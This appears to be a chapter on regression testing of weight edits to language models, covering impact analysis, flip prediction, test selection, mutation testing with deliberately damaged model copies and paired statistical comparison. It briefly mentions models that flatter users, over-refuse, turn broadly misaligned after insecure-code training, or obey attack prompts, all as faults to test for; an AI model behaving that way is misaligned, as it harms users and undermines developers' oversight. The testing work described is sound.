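Like `read_date`, an edited weight matrix has everything depending on it. In an ordinary dense network, every output of a matrix depends on every input, and the later layers use all of those outputs. Following the dependencies from any changed weight therefore leads to every word the model could write, so the estimated impact set is the whole model.

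Impact analysis of ordinary software can also find that a change affects the whole system. Jönsson and Lindvall draw a system of six parts in which each part eventually affects all the others, and they suggest ignoring distant effects or following only the kinds of link that are likely to pass a change on. Neither remedy helps with a dense matrix, because it connects every input to every output in a single step through links of the same kind. Arnold and Bohner thought an analysis might flag the entire system in 30% of cases at first and set a goal of 5%, but for a dense network the figure would be 100%.

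The number of changed weights doesn't limit the damage either. Changing a single weight alters the matrix's output for every prompt on which that weight's input isn't zero, which may be nearly all of them. One of the clinical networks described earlier lost 1,181 correct decisions after an edit to a single weight. But an edit to a million weights can have almost no effect if it acts only along directions that ordinary prompts hardly use.

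Some large models, known as mixture-of-experts models, are a partial exception. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each word fragment through only a few of them. An edit to one expert can't affect a conversation that never uses it, so a developer could log which experts each prompt uses and retest only the prompts that use the edited one, much as in dynamic analysis. But a long conversation may use most of the experts, which would leave few long prompts to skip.

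### Measuring overlap with the edited case

Without a call graph, a tester can still measure how strongly an edit acts on particular prompts. For a rank-one edit W + uvᵀ, the natural measure is the overlap v·x, where x is an input to the matrix W. The tester runs the unedited model once on each prompt, stores the inputs to W, and computes their dot products with v. Checking another candidate edit to the same matrix only requires new dot products with the stored inputs.

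Overlap predicts how far an edit will move the scores, but whether the answer changes also depends on the margin, which in the toy medicine case is the praise score minus the doctor score. The edit lowers the margin by 6 times the overlap. The ex-smoker and the user who takes a medicine both have an overlap of ½, so both margins fall by 3. The ex-smoker's margin falls from 2 to −1, so praise loses and the edit breaks the answer. The other user's margin falls from −1 to −4, so the doctor's answer wins by more than before. A tester who looks for high overlap and a small margin that the edit pushes toward zero would find the regression without running the edited model. In a real model, the calculation is only a rough guide because later layers alter the scores again.

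Gradients do a similar job for edits made by fine-tuning. The gradient of a prompt is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the model's error on that prompt rises as the weight increases. A small training step on the edited case e moves the weights by −ηgₑ, where gₑ is its gradient and η is the size of the step. The error on another prompt p then changes by about

−η(gₑ·gₚ).

The edit also helps the other prompt if the two gradients point in similar directions, and harms it if they point in opposite directions. With gₑ = (2, 1), gₚ = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1, the dot product is −1 and the error on p rises by about 0.1. To define the error, the tester needs a good answer to p, which can be the unedited model's own answer if it was acceptable. Gradients take more computation than overlaps because they require working backwards through the network for every prompt, and the formula becomes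 unreliable after many training steps.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

A developer can also learn from earlier edits. In *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), Jin and Ren use the associations between old examples and newly learned ones to forecast which old examples a model will forget. Their later work arranges these associations in a table, with a row for each new task and a column for each old example. It relies on the table being approximately low-rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of it.

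Suppose one edit raised the model's error by 2 points on question A and by 4 on question B, and a new edit raises the error on A by 3. If the rows of the table are multiples of one another, the developer can forecast a rise of 6 on B without testing it. In a real table, each row combines several patterns instead of being a multiple of one, so the developer has to test the new edit on enough questions to estimate how much of each pattern its row contains.

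Such forecasts require records from repeated fine-tuning runs, so Sheng and Lu consider them unsuitable for predicting what a new release of a model will break. They may suit weight edits better, because a developer who tests fifty candidate edits to the same model on the same questions has started to collect records of this kind. However, those records provide no information about questions that were not tested.

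### Comparing the two models' outputs and internal states

The remaining methods need the edited model, but they still count as prediction because nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. Judging usually takes the most effort in testing a language model, so running the original and edited models on many prompts is a useful way to decide which answers a person should read.

One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. For a choice between several answers,

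KL(old ‖ new) = the sum over all answers of p_old × ln(p_old ÷ p_new).

The KL divergence between a model's output probabilities before and after an edit is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. But a large divergence does not always mean a changed answer. If the probabilities of answers A and B go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23 and A is still more likely. If they go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.08, but B becomes the more likely answer.

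Researchers disagree about how well divergence predicts forgetting. In two 2025 studies cited by Sheng and Lu, Shenfeld and colleagues found it a strong and consistent predictor, while Chen and colleagues found its value limited and inconsistent. Both studies looked at the total amount a model forgot after fine-tuning, and a tester can't work out from that total which answers went wrong.

Model diffing compares what happens inside the unedited and edited models. One tool is the crosscoder, a separate network trained on the internal states of both models at once. It learns a large dictionary of features, ideally recognisable ones such as "the user sounds proud", and describes each internal state as a combination of a few of them. Each feature has one direction in the unedited model and another in the edited model. If one of these directions has almost no length, the edit may have added or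 removed that feature.

Model diffing is mainly useful because it can reveal a change nobody thought to test for. The OpenAI researchers who found a stronger "toxic character" pattern in misaligned models used a similar comparison of internal features. But training a crosscoder takes far more computing than the other methods, and its description of the internal states is never exact, so it could miss a small edit. A person also has to interpret the features and guess how they will affect the model's answers.

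### No signal works for every task

Sheng and Lu ran the most direct test of such signals. They compared successive models from the same family, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, in five pairs: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, Mistral v0.2 and v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2. They treated Llama-2 and Llama-3 as a separate case because the newer model was so much stronger. Each model always chose the most probable next word fragment, to avoid randomness, as it answered questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two math benchmarks (GSM8K and the harder MATH), and two that ask for short programs (HumanEval and MBPP).

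The researchers then tried to predict the negative flips, using the same denominator as here. Some of their signals use only one model:

- confidence, the probability the model gives its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of the word fragments it wrote;
- logit margin, the gap between the raw scores of the top two options;
- attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the question.

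Others compare the two versions:

- output divergence, the KL divergence between their probabilities for the options, or a symmetric version of it;
- token divergence, the same idea applied to each word fragment of a longer answer;
- likelihood drift, the difference between the average log-probabilities that the two models give the same answer;
- representation drift, the angle-based distance between their internal states in the last layer.

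If the new model gives each word fragment of its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the old model would have given each one 0.25, the likelihood drift is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.69. The drift is positive because the answer was less likely under the old model.

A signal might look useful only because it contains the same information as the new model's confidence. To rule this out, Sheng and Lu fitted a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) that predicts flips from confidence alone and a second that also uses the signal, then tested both on questions held back from the fitting. They scored each regression by the chance that it ranks a random flip above a random answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal's added value is the second regression's score minus the first's.

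The table gives the range over the five main pairs. The last column shows how much likelihood drift adds when measured on the new model's answer.

| Benchmark | Negative flip rate | Score of old model's confidence | Score of new model's confidence | Added by likelihood drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7% to 29.3% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.85 | Not used |
| GPQA | 29.4% to 47.2% | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | Not used |
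| GSM8K | 2.6% to 23.6% | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH | 5.2% to 55.2% | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval | 10.4% to 25.4% | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP | 10.1% to 14.0% | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 scored only 0.6 points lower than Llama-3, but it missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama-3 had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to answer without working through the question. On GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, luck must explain many of the flips between right and wrong answers.

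No signal worked best everywhere. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new model's confidence was usually enough. Likelihood drift and token divergence helped most often on programs and on MATH, where they gave clear gains for three of the five pairs. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence fails here because a long answer can be fluent and confident but still contain a mistake. Representation drift was erratic, raising the score by as much as 0.135 on MATH for one pair but lowering it on HumanEval for all three pairs where they could compute it. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

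Output divergence scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on MMLU-Pro, but Sheng and Lu rightly treat it separately. If the old model answered a question correctly, any change of option is a flip, so measuring output divergence comes close to measuring the flips it is supposed to predict.

All these scores assume that the tester knows which questions the old model got right. Without that information, the score for the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably partly because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong, which can't be negative flips. The scores for some comparisons fell less. For the two Qwen2 models on HumanEval, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

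Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they report, the comparison signal identified 27% to 31% of the flips, compared with about 10% for a random choice. But the old model also gave wrong answers to questions the new one had got right, so accuracy rose clearly in only one case, by 1.8 points. The true benefit is probably smaller, since the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, and two of the cases had only 26 and 17 flips. This fallback could be dangerous for a safety edit, because the two models should differ most on the prompts the edit was meant to fix, and the unedited model would answer those harmfully.

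These were new versions of whole models, not small edits, so the flip rates and scores don't carry over directly. An edit usually leaves most of the weights alone, and its effects may be concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. An edit is easier to study in one respect, because the edited model normally has the same vocabulary and layer sizes as the original. A tester can therefore compute all these signals, whereas Sheng and Lu could measure representation drift for only three of their five pairs. Before the edit exists, though, only signals computed from the old model alone are available. For programs, the only such signal is the old model's confidence, which was erratic, with scores from 0.44 to 0.70. None of the benchmarks resembles a conversation about medicine, where a bad answer may be warm, fluent and confident. Comparison signals therefore seem more promising than confidence for such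 conversations, but nobody has tested them there.

### An impact list for the medicine edit

The developer of the medicine edit has no call graph, but can still list what may change by looking for conversations with related meanings. The target conversation has four traits: the user has stopped something, it was a prescribed medicine, the user is pleased about it, and the right response is to refer them to a doctor. Any other conversation with one of these traits might share some of the model's internal directions, as the ex-smoker's does in the toy case.

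| Conversation | What it shares with the target | What might go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up smoking, sugar or a bad job | Stopping something, being pleased | The model warns instead of congratulating |
| Suddenly giving up alcohol after years of heavy drinking | Stopping something, real medical danger | The model offers only praise, or only a vague warning |
| Asking what to do about a missed dose | Medicine | The model says "See your doctor" and gives no answer |
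| Finishing a course of antibiotics, or stopping on a doctor's advice | Stopping a medicine | The model treats the user as careless |
| Stopping a new tablet because of a swollen face and trouble breathing | Stopping a medicine | The model urges the user to go back on it, or suggests an appointment instead of emergency help |
| Asking about a sprained ankle or a vaccine | Medical advice | The model refuses to help or becomes alarmist |
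| Passing an exam or cooking a first meal | Being pleased | The model turns cold |
| Showing off a reckless investment | Wanting approval | The model's flattery gets better or worse |
| Writing a story about a character who throws away her pills | The words alone | The model lectures the author |

The case of the swollen face deserves the most attention. An edit that makes the model discourage people from stopping their medicine could do more harm in this case than the original fault. The harm would also be easy to miss, because an answer that recommends a doctor looks like a success.

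The Ericsson result suggests that even a careful list will miss a lot. To find kinds of conversation the list missed, the developer can run both models on a large, varied set of prompts and read the answers that changed most. Suppose there are 2,000 prompts, the edit has spoiled the answers to 100 of them, and a person has time to read 200 pairs of answers. If the ranking works as well as the better results in Sheng and Lu's fallback test, the reader will find about 30 of the spoiled answers and miss the other 70, whereas a random selection would find about 10. The ranked selection overstates how common the damage is, because 15% of the pairs read contain a spoiled answer, compared with 5% of the full set. The developer needs a separate random sample to estimate the true rate.

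The developer should date and keep the list of predictions, then mark which of the regressions found later were on it. After several edits, the developer can calculate the recall of these predictions, which is the share of the regressions found that were on the list. The developers at Ericsson never knew the recall of theirs.

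## Choosing which tests to rerun

The developer of the medicine edit will have tests from earlier releases, as well as new ones suggested by the impact list. Programmers use the term "regression test selection" for choosing which old tests to rerun after a change, which they do because running every test is often impractical. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, by Memon, Gao and colleagues, reports that Google's programmers changed its shared code about once a second in 2016, and that even 150 million test runs a day were too few to test each change separately.

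### What makes a selection safe

A selection is safe if it includes every test whose result the change could alter. Rothermel and Harrold (1996) worked out the conditions that guarantee safety in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*. No general procedure can find exactly those tests in advance, so safe methods select a larger set: every test that runs new or changed code, or that used to run code since deleted. If only the code has changed, all other tests must give the same results as before.

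Testers find the larger set from a coverage record, which lists the parts of the program that each test ran last time. Here is one for the pharmacy program, which has five functions, each in its own file.

| Test | Dates | Supply | Reminders | Report | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "3 May" becomes the right date | Yes | | | | |
| 30 tablets at two a day last 15 days | Yes | Yes | | | |
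| A patient with 3 days left gets a message | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| The report lists the right patients from a stored file | | | | Yes | |
| The label shows the right expiry date | Yes | | | | Yes |

A change to the supply file requires rerunning the second and third tests. A change to the dates file requires rerunning every test except the one for the report.

A more detailed record of the code each test runs selects fewer tests. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, by Rothermel and Harrold, uses the example of a small program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which is an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. The record lists each step a test takes from one statement to the next. If a programmer rewrites only the line that reports the error, the method selects only the second test, whereas a record of which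 source files each test uses would select all three.

The guarantee holds only if the old program passed every test, the tester can recognise obsolete tests, whose expected result is no longer the right one, and everything except the code stays the same. For example, if the stored file in the pharmacy's report test is left over from an earlier test, a change to the supply code can alter the report's result without the record showing any connection.

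Real projects often break the first condition. In *COVRIG*, Marinescu, Hosek and Cadar (2014) ran the tests for 250 versions of each of six open-source programs. Some tests failed in 275 of the 1,500 versions, though a few of these failures may have come from running old code on a newer system.

### How much selection saves and misses

Ekstazi is a selection tool that records which files each test uses and skips a test if none of its files have changed. Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) adapted it to .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, in *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*. The adapted version cut testing time by an average of 44% on open-source projects and by 65% on a Microsoft project whose build system already skipped some unnecessary tests.

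In theory such a tool misses nothing. Mansky (2021), in *Regression Test Selection*, gives computer-checked proofs that two methods of this general kind are safe. But a tool can have bugs even when its method is safe. Zhu, Legunsen and colleagues, in *A Framework for Checking Regression Test Selection Tools*, fed 31,000 changing programs to Ekstazi, Clover and STARTS and compared the results with those from running every test. They found 27 bugs, at least six in each tool. Not all of these are missed failures, because the checks looked for unnecessary tests and crashes as well as newly failing tests that a tool had skipped. Tools also differ in how many tests they select. *An empirical comparison of four Java-based regression test selection techniques* found that STARTS selected more tests than Ekstazi, and that OpenClover selected the most.

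Facebook, now Meta, gave up the guarantee in exchange for larger savings. In 2018 its engineers described a model trained on past test results to predict which tests a change is likely to break. Running only those tests halved the cost of testing while still catching over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes.

The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. If the selection has an independent 95% chance of catching each failing test, it misses 5% of the changes that break one test but only 0.25% of those that break two. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that close to half of the faulty changes at Google broke only one test target, the unit Google schedules. With that many single failures, a selection that catches each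 failing target 95% of the time would miss at least 2.4% of faulty changes, far more than Facebook's 0.1%.

Google at first ran every test that depended on changed code, but by 2012 it was running short of machines. In the month that Memon and colleagues studied, changes affected 5.6 million test targets, of which 91% passed at least once and never failed. Only 1.23% switched between passing and failing for a reason other than flakiness (a flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code).

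Google now also ranks tests by how likely they are to have just broken. Running the top 25% finds 85% of breakages, and the median time to detect a newly broken test fell from 107 minutes to 37. Google still runs all the affected tests, but less often, so the 15% of breakages that the top 25% misses don't go undetected for long.

### Why an edited model needs the whole suite

Every prompt passes through an edited dense layer, so every test uses the changed weights. Under Rothermel and Harrold's rule, rerunning the whole suite is the only choice known to be safe. A tester could skip a prompt after proving that the edit can't change its answer, as in the toy medicine case, where the cooking input has zero overlap with v. Nobody has a practical way to prove this for ordinary prompts in a large language model.

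Test selection tools built for code don't show which behaviours a weight edit has changed. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that retraining part of a system changes its behaviour in a way that dependency graphs can't show. A tool that tracks only source code will detect no change after a weight edit and may skip every test. If the developer lists the weights file as a test dependency, the tool will select every test that loads the model, which is correct but doesn't reduce the number of model tests to run.

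Running the whole suite for one edit is practical. Google has to test a constant stream of changes, but a model developer may release only a few edits a month. A suite of 20,000 prompts with answers of 500 tokens (word fragments) each requires 10 million tokens, which a well-equipped server can usually produce in a few hours. Tests in which the model works as an agent for many steps take longer.

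Judging answers usually takes more work than producing them, and safe selection can reduce the judging. If both models give the same answer to a prompt, word for word, the old verdict still stands. The tester should turn off random sampling for this comparison. Skipping identical answers will greatly reduce the judging for multiple-choice questions but not for long answers, which tend to diverge after a few words. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the models would differ with sampling turned on, so the most dangerous cases still need repeated runs.

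Rothermel and Harrold's conditions apply to a model too, and they take some work to meet:

- The unedited model fails many tests, so the developer has to run it on the same suite and record its results before looking for regressions.
- Some old tests will be obsolete. If a test of friendliness expects the model to congratulate somebody for stopping their tablets, a good edit will fail it, and the developer has to correct the expected answer before the run.
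- The system prompt, number format, sampling settings and judge must be the same for both models. A new version of the judge can look just like a regression.

### Edits that leave some prompts untouched

A few designs do allow a safe selection smaller than the whole suite, because the changed part is skipped for some prompts.

| Design | Tests the developer could skip | What to verify first |
| --- | --- | --- |
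| A gate applies the correction only when it detects certain internal states | Those on which the gate never opens | A closed gate changes nothing at all, instead of making a small change |
| The product loads an adapter only for some requests | Those that never use the adapter | Nobody has added the adapter to the main weights, and the system does not reuse internal states saved while the adapter was on |
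| A mixture-of-experts model has an edit to one expert | Those that never use that expert | Other users' prompts can't affect which experts a prompt uses |

For a gate or an expert, a log from the unedited model is enough to tell whether a test needs rerunning. The edited and unedited models are in exactly the same state until the edited part is first used, so if an answer never uses it, both models give the same answer. The log has to cover every word fragment the model reads or writes. It applies only to the answer from that run, because with random sampling the next answer might differ and use the edited part.

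If all conversations in a product share a system prompt, and a few words of that prompt go through the edited expert, then every conversation uses that expert and the developer has to rerun the whole suite.

Before relying on an exception, the developer should run a few hundred of the tests marked as skippable on both the edited and unedited models and compare the raw scores for each possible next word fragment. Any difference means that the claim behind the exception is wrong or that something else has changed. The developer should first run the unedited model twice to check that its scores are repeatable, because on many systems the rounding depends on how many requests the machine is handling at once.

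### Ranking the tests for trial edits

A developer may try fifty versions of an edit before choosing one, so running the whole suite on each would be wasteful. Most versions will fail quickly if the tests most likely to reveal regressions run first. As at Google, the developer can use a ranked subset of tests for these early checks because a complete run follows later.

The impact list and the overlap and divergence measures give the developer a first ranking. Records of earlier trial edits improve it, since a question that several of them broke is worth asking early. But such records can mislead when tests are flaky. At Google, 41% of the 115,160 test targets that both passed and failed during the month were flaky. Memon and colleagues decided against simply rerunning whatever had failed recently, because that would have selected mostly flaky tests.

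Language models have the same problem. If a model is almost equally likely to answer a question well or badly, the result will flip often, whatever the edit. If the model answers a question wrongly after 10 of 50 trial edits, but also in 10 of 50 runs without an edit, the failures are not evidence that the edits did damage, and the question should not rank highly. A question that the model gets wrong after 10 of the trial edits but in none of the unedited runs should rank near the top.

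Distance from the change is a less reliable guide for models than for code. Google's test targets hardly ever broke when they were more than ten dependency steps away from the changed code. In models, however, training on insecure code also damaged answers unrelated to code. A ranking based only on similarity to the medicine conversations would put questions unrelated to medicine last.

### A suite in layers for the medicine edit

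The suite below separates quick checks on trial edits from the full run before release. The counts are a starting point, since the right counts depend on how small a regression the developer needs to detect.

| Layer | Purpose | On every trial edit | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target tests | Check that users who stop a prescribed medicine no longer get praise | 100 | 200 new ones |
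| Paraphrases and translations | Check that the fix works in slang, in other languages and late in long chats | 200 | 1,000 new ones |
| Near neighbours | Check that related conversations keep their good answers | 500 | 500 new ones |
| Full safety suite | Check that no other harmful behaviour has appeared or returned | The 200 ranked highest | All 5,000 |
| General ability | Check knowledge, mathematics, code and writing | 300 | All 10,000 |
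| Random sample of past use | Find regressions that nobody thought of | None | 2,000 new ones |

Testing each trial edit requires 1,300 answers, and the final run requires 18,700. Fifty trials and one final run therefore require 83,700 answers, compared with 935,000 if the developer ran the final suite on every trial.

The near neighbours come from the nine kinds of conversation on the impact list, with 50 of each and an extra 50 for the user with a swollen face. They get the most tests in every trial because an edit is most likely to do damage there and the developer can easily overcorrect. For example, an edit that passes all 100 target tests by telling every user to see a doctor will fail these tests.

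If a language model translates one English message into ten languages, the translations may all share the original's sentence structure and polite tone. Real users write "came off my meds lol" or mention their tablets in passing while asking about something else. A native speaker should therefore write some of the messages in each language.

The full safety suite includes the target tests for every earlier edit, along with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reveal over-refusal.

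Past conversations show what people ask, but a random sample of them can miss rare situations. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000, so rare but dangerous cases need their own tests. The developer must also have the right to use the conversations, and should remove personal details before anyone reads them.

The final run needs held-out tests because a developer who compares fifty trial edits on the same 100 target tests will tend to pick one that does well on those 100 in particular. If the edit fails the final run and the developer uses the failures to improve it, those tests are no longer held out, so the next version needs new ones.

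### Shortened benchmarks

General ability is the largest layer of tests, so it is the most tempting one to cut. A shortened benchmark is used to estimate a model's full score from a small part of the test. The best-known collection, tinyBenchmarks (2024), uses 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions to estimate the score on all of them, typically to within about two percentage points.

One way to build such a subset is to group questions by which of many earlier models got them right, then use one question from each group to represent the rest. If a group has 140 of a benchmark's 14,000 questions, its representative counts for 1% of the estimated score. Another way is to estimate each question's difficulty and the new model's ability, then use these to predict whether the model would get the remaining questions right.

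Both methods assume that the new model's mistakes follow the same pattern as those of earlier models. An edit can break this pattern by damaging one small area and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, the safety prefix for Aya-23 lowered the model's computer security score by 14 points. MMLU has 100 questions on that subject, so at least 14 went from right to wrong. A random subset of 100 questions from the whole benchmark has only about a 10% chance of including any of those 14. If it included one, the estimated score would fall by one point, which is within the method's usual error.

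A carefully chosen subset of tests can do better or worse than a random one. Suppose an edit damages a model's performance on computer security, which the subset represents with a single question. If the model still answers that question correctly, the estimate will show no damage in that subject. If the model answers it incorrectly, the estimate will exaggerate the damage without showing where it is.

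Shortened benchmarks are still useful for trial edits. Some factual edits lowered a model's scores on every kind of task, and 100 questions are enough to detect such a collapse. Shortened benchmarks can't replace the full benchmark before release, when the developer is looking for individual negative flips as well as a lower average.

### Measuring what the suite catches

A test suite that finds no regressions may be bad at finding them. Programmers check for this with mutation testing. They plant small faults in copies of the program, known as mutants, and count how many mutants make at least one test fail.

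In the pharmacy program, suppose `remind` sends a message when fewer than 7 days of medicine are left. A mutant sends it when 7 or fewer are left. The existing test uses a patient with 3 days left, who gets the message either way, so it doesn't detect the mutant. This shows the programmer that the suite needs a test for a patient with exactly 7 days left.

This is only useful if a suite that catches mutants also catches real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues checked this with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared a test suite that missed it with a suite that caught it because of one added or improved test. If that test also catches mutants that the first suite missed, the mutants are a fair substitute for the fault.

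Mutants could stand in for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no mutants that could stand in for them. How well tests caught real faults was also more closely related to how well they caught mutants than to how much of the code they ran. Just and colleagues could use only faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes, which ruled out most of the 1,179 candidate fixes. Mutants may be a poorer substitute for messier faults.

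Google has used mutation testing on a much larger scale. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that programmers who saw undetected mutants in their code wrote more tests, and that those tests caught more of the later mutants. They also examined serious faults that Google had already fixed, and their evidence suggests that mutation testing would have pointed to missing tests when programmers introduced those faults.

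A developer can do the same with a model by making copies of it, each with one deliberate fault that a given layer of the suite should catch.

| Damage to the copy | Layer that should catch it |
| --- | --- |
| Praises users for stopping their medicine, but only in Portuguese | Paraphrases and translations |
| Tells a user with a swollen face to go back on the tablet | Near neighbours |
| Obeys an attack prompt that the unedited model resists | Full safety suite |
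| Makes mistakes with percentages | General ability |
| Adds health warnings to recipes | Random sample of past use |

The work takes five steps:

1. Somebody who did not write the suite makes the damaged copies, for example by fine-tuning each one on a few bad answers.
2. That person confirms with separate prompts that each copy has the intended fault. Many small changes to weights have no noticeable effect, and a copy that still behaves normally would wrongly count as a miss.
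3. The tester runs the suite on all the copies, mixed with a few undamaged ones, and applies the same pass mark as for a real edit.
4. The share of damaged copies that fail is an estimate of the suite's catch rate. The share of undamaged copies that fail shows how often it raises a false alarm.
5. The tester writes new tests for the faults that the suite missed, then measures the catch rate again with new copies. The old ones would now give too high a figure.

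The result gives an estimate of the catch rate c in the earlier formula for the risk that remains after testing. If the suite catches 16 of 20 copies, the estimate is 80%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Over that range, an edit with a 50% starting risk of causing a regression would have between about a 6% and a 31% chance of a hidden regression after passing.

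How the weights are damaged affects the estimate even more. Adding random noise to all the weights is easy, but it tends to harm everything at once, so almost any test will catch it. Twenty noisy copies may therefore be little more informative than one. Petrović and colleagues similarly found that mutants of the same line of code usually either all failed the tests or all passed, so Google makes only one mutant per line.

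Fine-tuned copies can also be too easy to catch. If the narrow training causes wider misbehaviour, as the insecure code did, the suite may detect the wider misbehaviour but miss the planted fault. The tester should check which tests failed before crediting the suite with finding the fault.

Nobody has shown that damaged copies of a language model resemble the regressions that real edits cause. Just and colleagues could compare mutants with real faults because software projects record both the fault and the test that exposed it. Developers of edited models could keep similar records. Whenever a user found a regression that the test suite had missed, the developer would write a test for it and run that test on the damaged copies the suite had also missed. If such tests regularly caught some of those copies, the copies would be a reasonable substitute for real regressions. Until then, the share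 of damaged copies that a suite catches is best treated as an upper limit on the share of real regressions it would catch, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to look for.

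## Deciding whether the edited model passes

After the final run, the developer must decide whether the differences between the two models' answers are acceptable. A computer can check a test of the pharmacy program because the test has one right result, such as a certain date for "3 May". But a model could give thousands of different good replies to a user who has stopped their tablets, so the developer writes down what a good reply must and must not do. A person or another model then judges each reply without knowing which model wrote it.

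Much of the work in deciding whether an edit passes is separating its effects from the model's ordinary variation between runs.

### Comparing the models item by item

Both models should answer the same items under identical settings, including the length limit and the random seeds. The length limit matters because a grader will usually mark a cut-off answer wrong. Sheng and Lu excluded cut-off answers to avoid mistaking them for regressions. But if the product has the same limit, the developer should count them, because users will get them too.

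The seed determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. Using the same seed for the original and edited models helps only a little, because once they choose different words, the rest of their answers diverge. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that fixing the seed works only on exactly the same model.

Suppose the unedited model gets 1,700 of 2,000 items right and the edited model gets 1,704.

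| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model right | 1,640 | 60 |
| Unedited model wrong | 64 | 236 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 124 items on which the models disagree. If the edit made the model neither better nor worse overall, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

(60 − 64)² ÷ (60 + 64) = 0.13.

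Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 0.13 is no evidence that overall accuracy changed.

The developer also needs to know how large a loss is still consistent with the data. Accuracy rose by 4 items, or 0.2 points. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves this figure, is about √124 ÷ 2,000, or 0.56 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.9 to +1.3 points. If the developer decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to one point, the edit passes, because the whole interval lies above −1.

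The edited model passes only because the comparison is paired. If the developer had treated the two scores as results from unrelated sets of questions, the interval would run from −2.0 to +2.4 points and the model would fail. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When a model solves about half of them, an unpaired comparison can confirm only differences of 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

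The edit passes even though 60 of the 1,700 items broke, a negative flip rate of 3.5%. McNemar's test and the margin both let gains on some items make up for losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object to treating knowledge this way, since recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The objection is stronger for medical advice, because 64 better answers about mathematics do not make up for one that tells a user with a swollen face to keep taking the tablet.

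### How many of the flips are noise

Before blaming the edit for all 60 broken items, the developer should run the unedited model twice and compare the runs. Suppose 50 items pass in the first run and fail in the second, and another 50 do the reverse. Then the developer can attribute only about 10 of the 60 to the edit, and can't tell which 10. That estimate is uncertain because both counts vary by chance. If they vary independently, the edit might have broken anywhere from 0 to 30 items.

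*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise on Llama-3.1 8B with 25,282 questions and random sampling turned off. Repeating the same command changed the verdict on 1.3% of the questions. Switching the hardware or the serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%, because tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Random sampling adds much more noise. On one benchmark, even a fairly low sampling setting changed about 20% of the verdicts from run to run.

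More flips do not always mean a worse model. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the verdicts, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should test for lower accuracy instead of setting a limit on flips. That makes sense for compression, which should leave the model about as good as before. With a safety edit, some items matter individually, so the developer needs both the change in accuracy and the flip rate.

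Wang distinguishes between noise from a model answering the same question differently each time and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first kind, but that is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. In the worked case, it accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. If each model answered every item ten times, the interval would narrow from ±1.1 points to about ±0.6. Spreading the same number of answers over 20,000 different items would narrow it further, to about ±0.3, but would require writing those items.

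Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated answers to look for changes in single items. The method, the reliable change index, comes from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has changed by more than the error of the test. Here each question takes the place of a patient:

index = (new share right − old share right) ÷ typical error of that difference.

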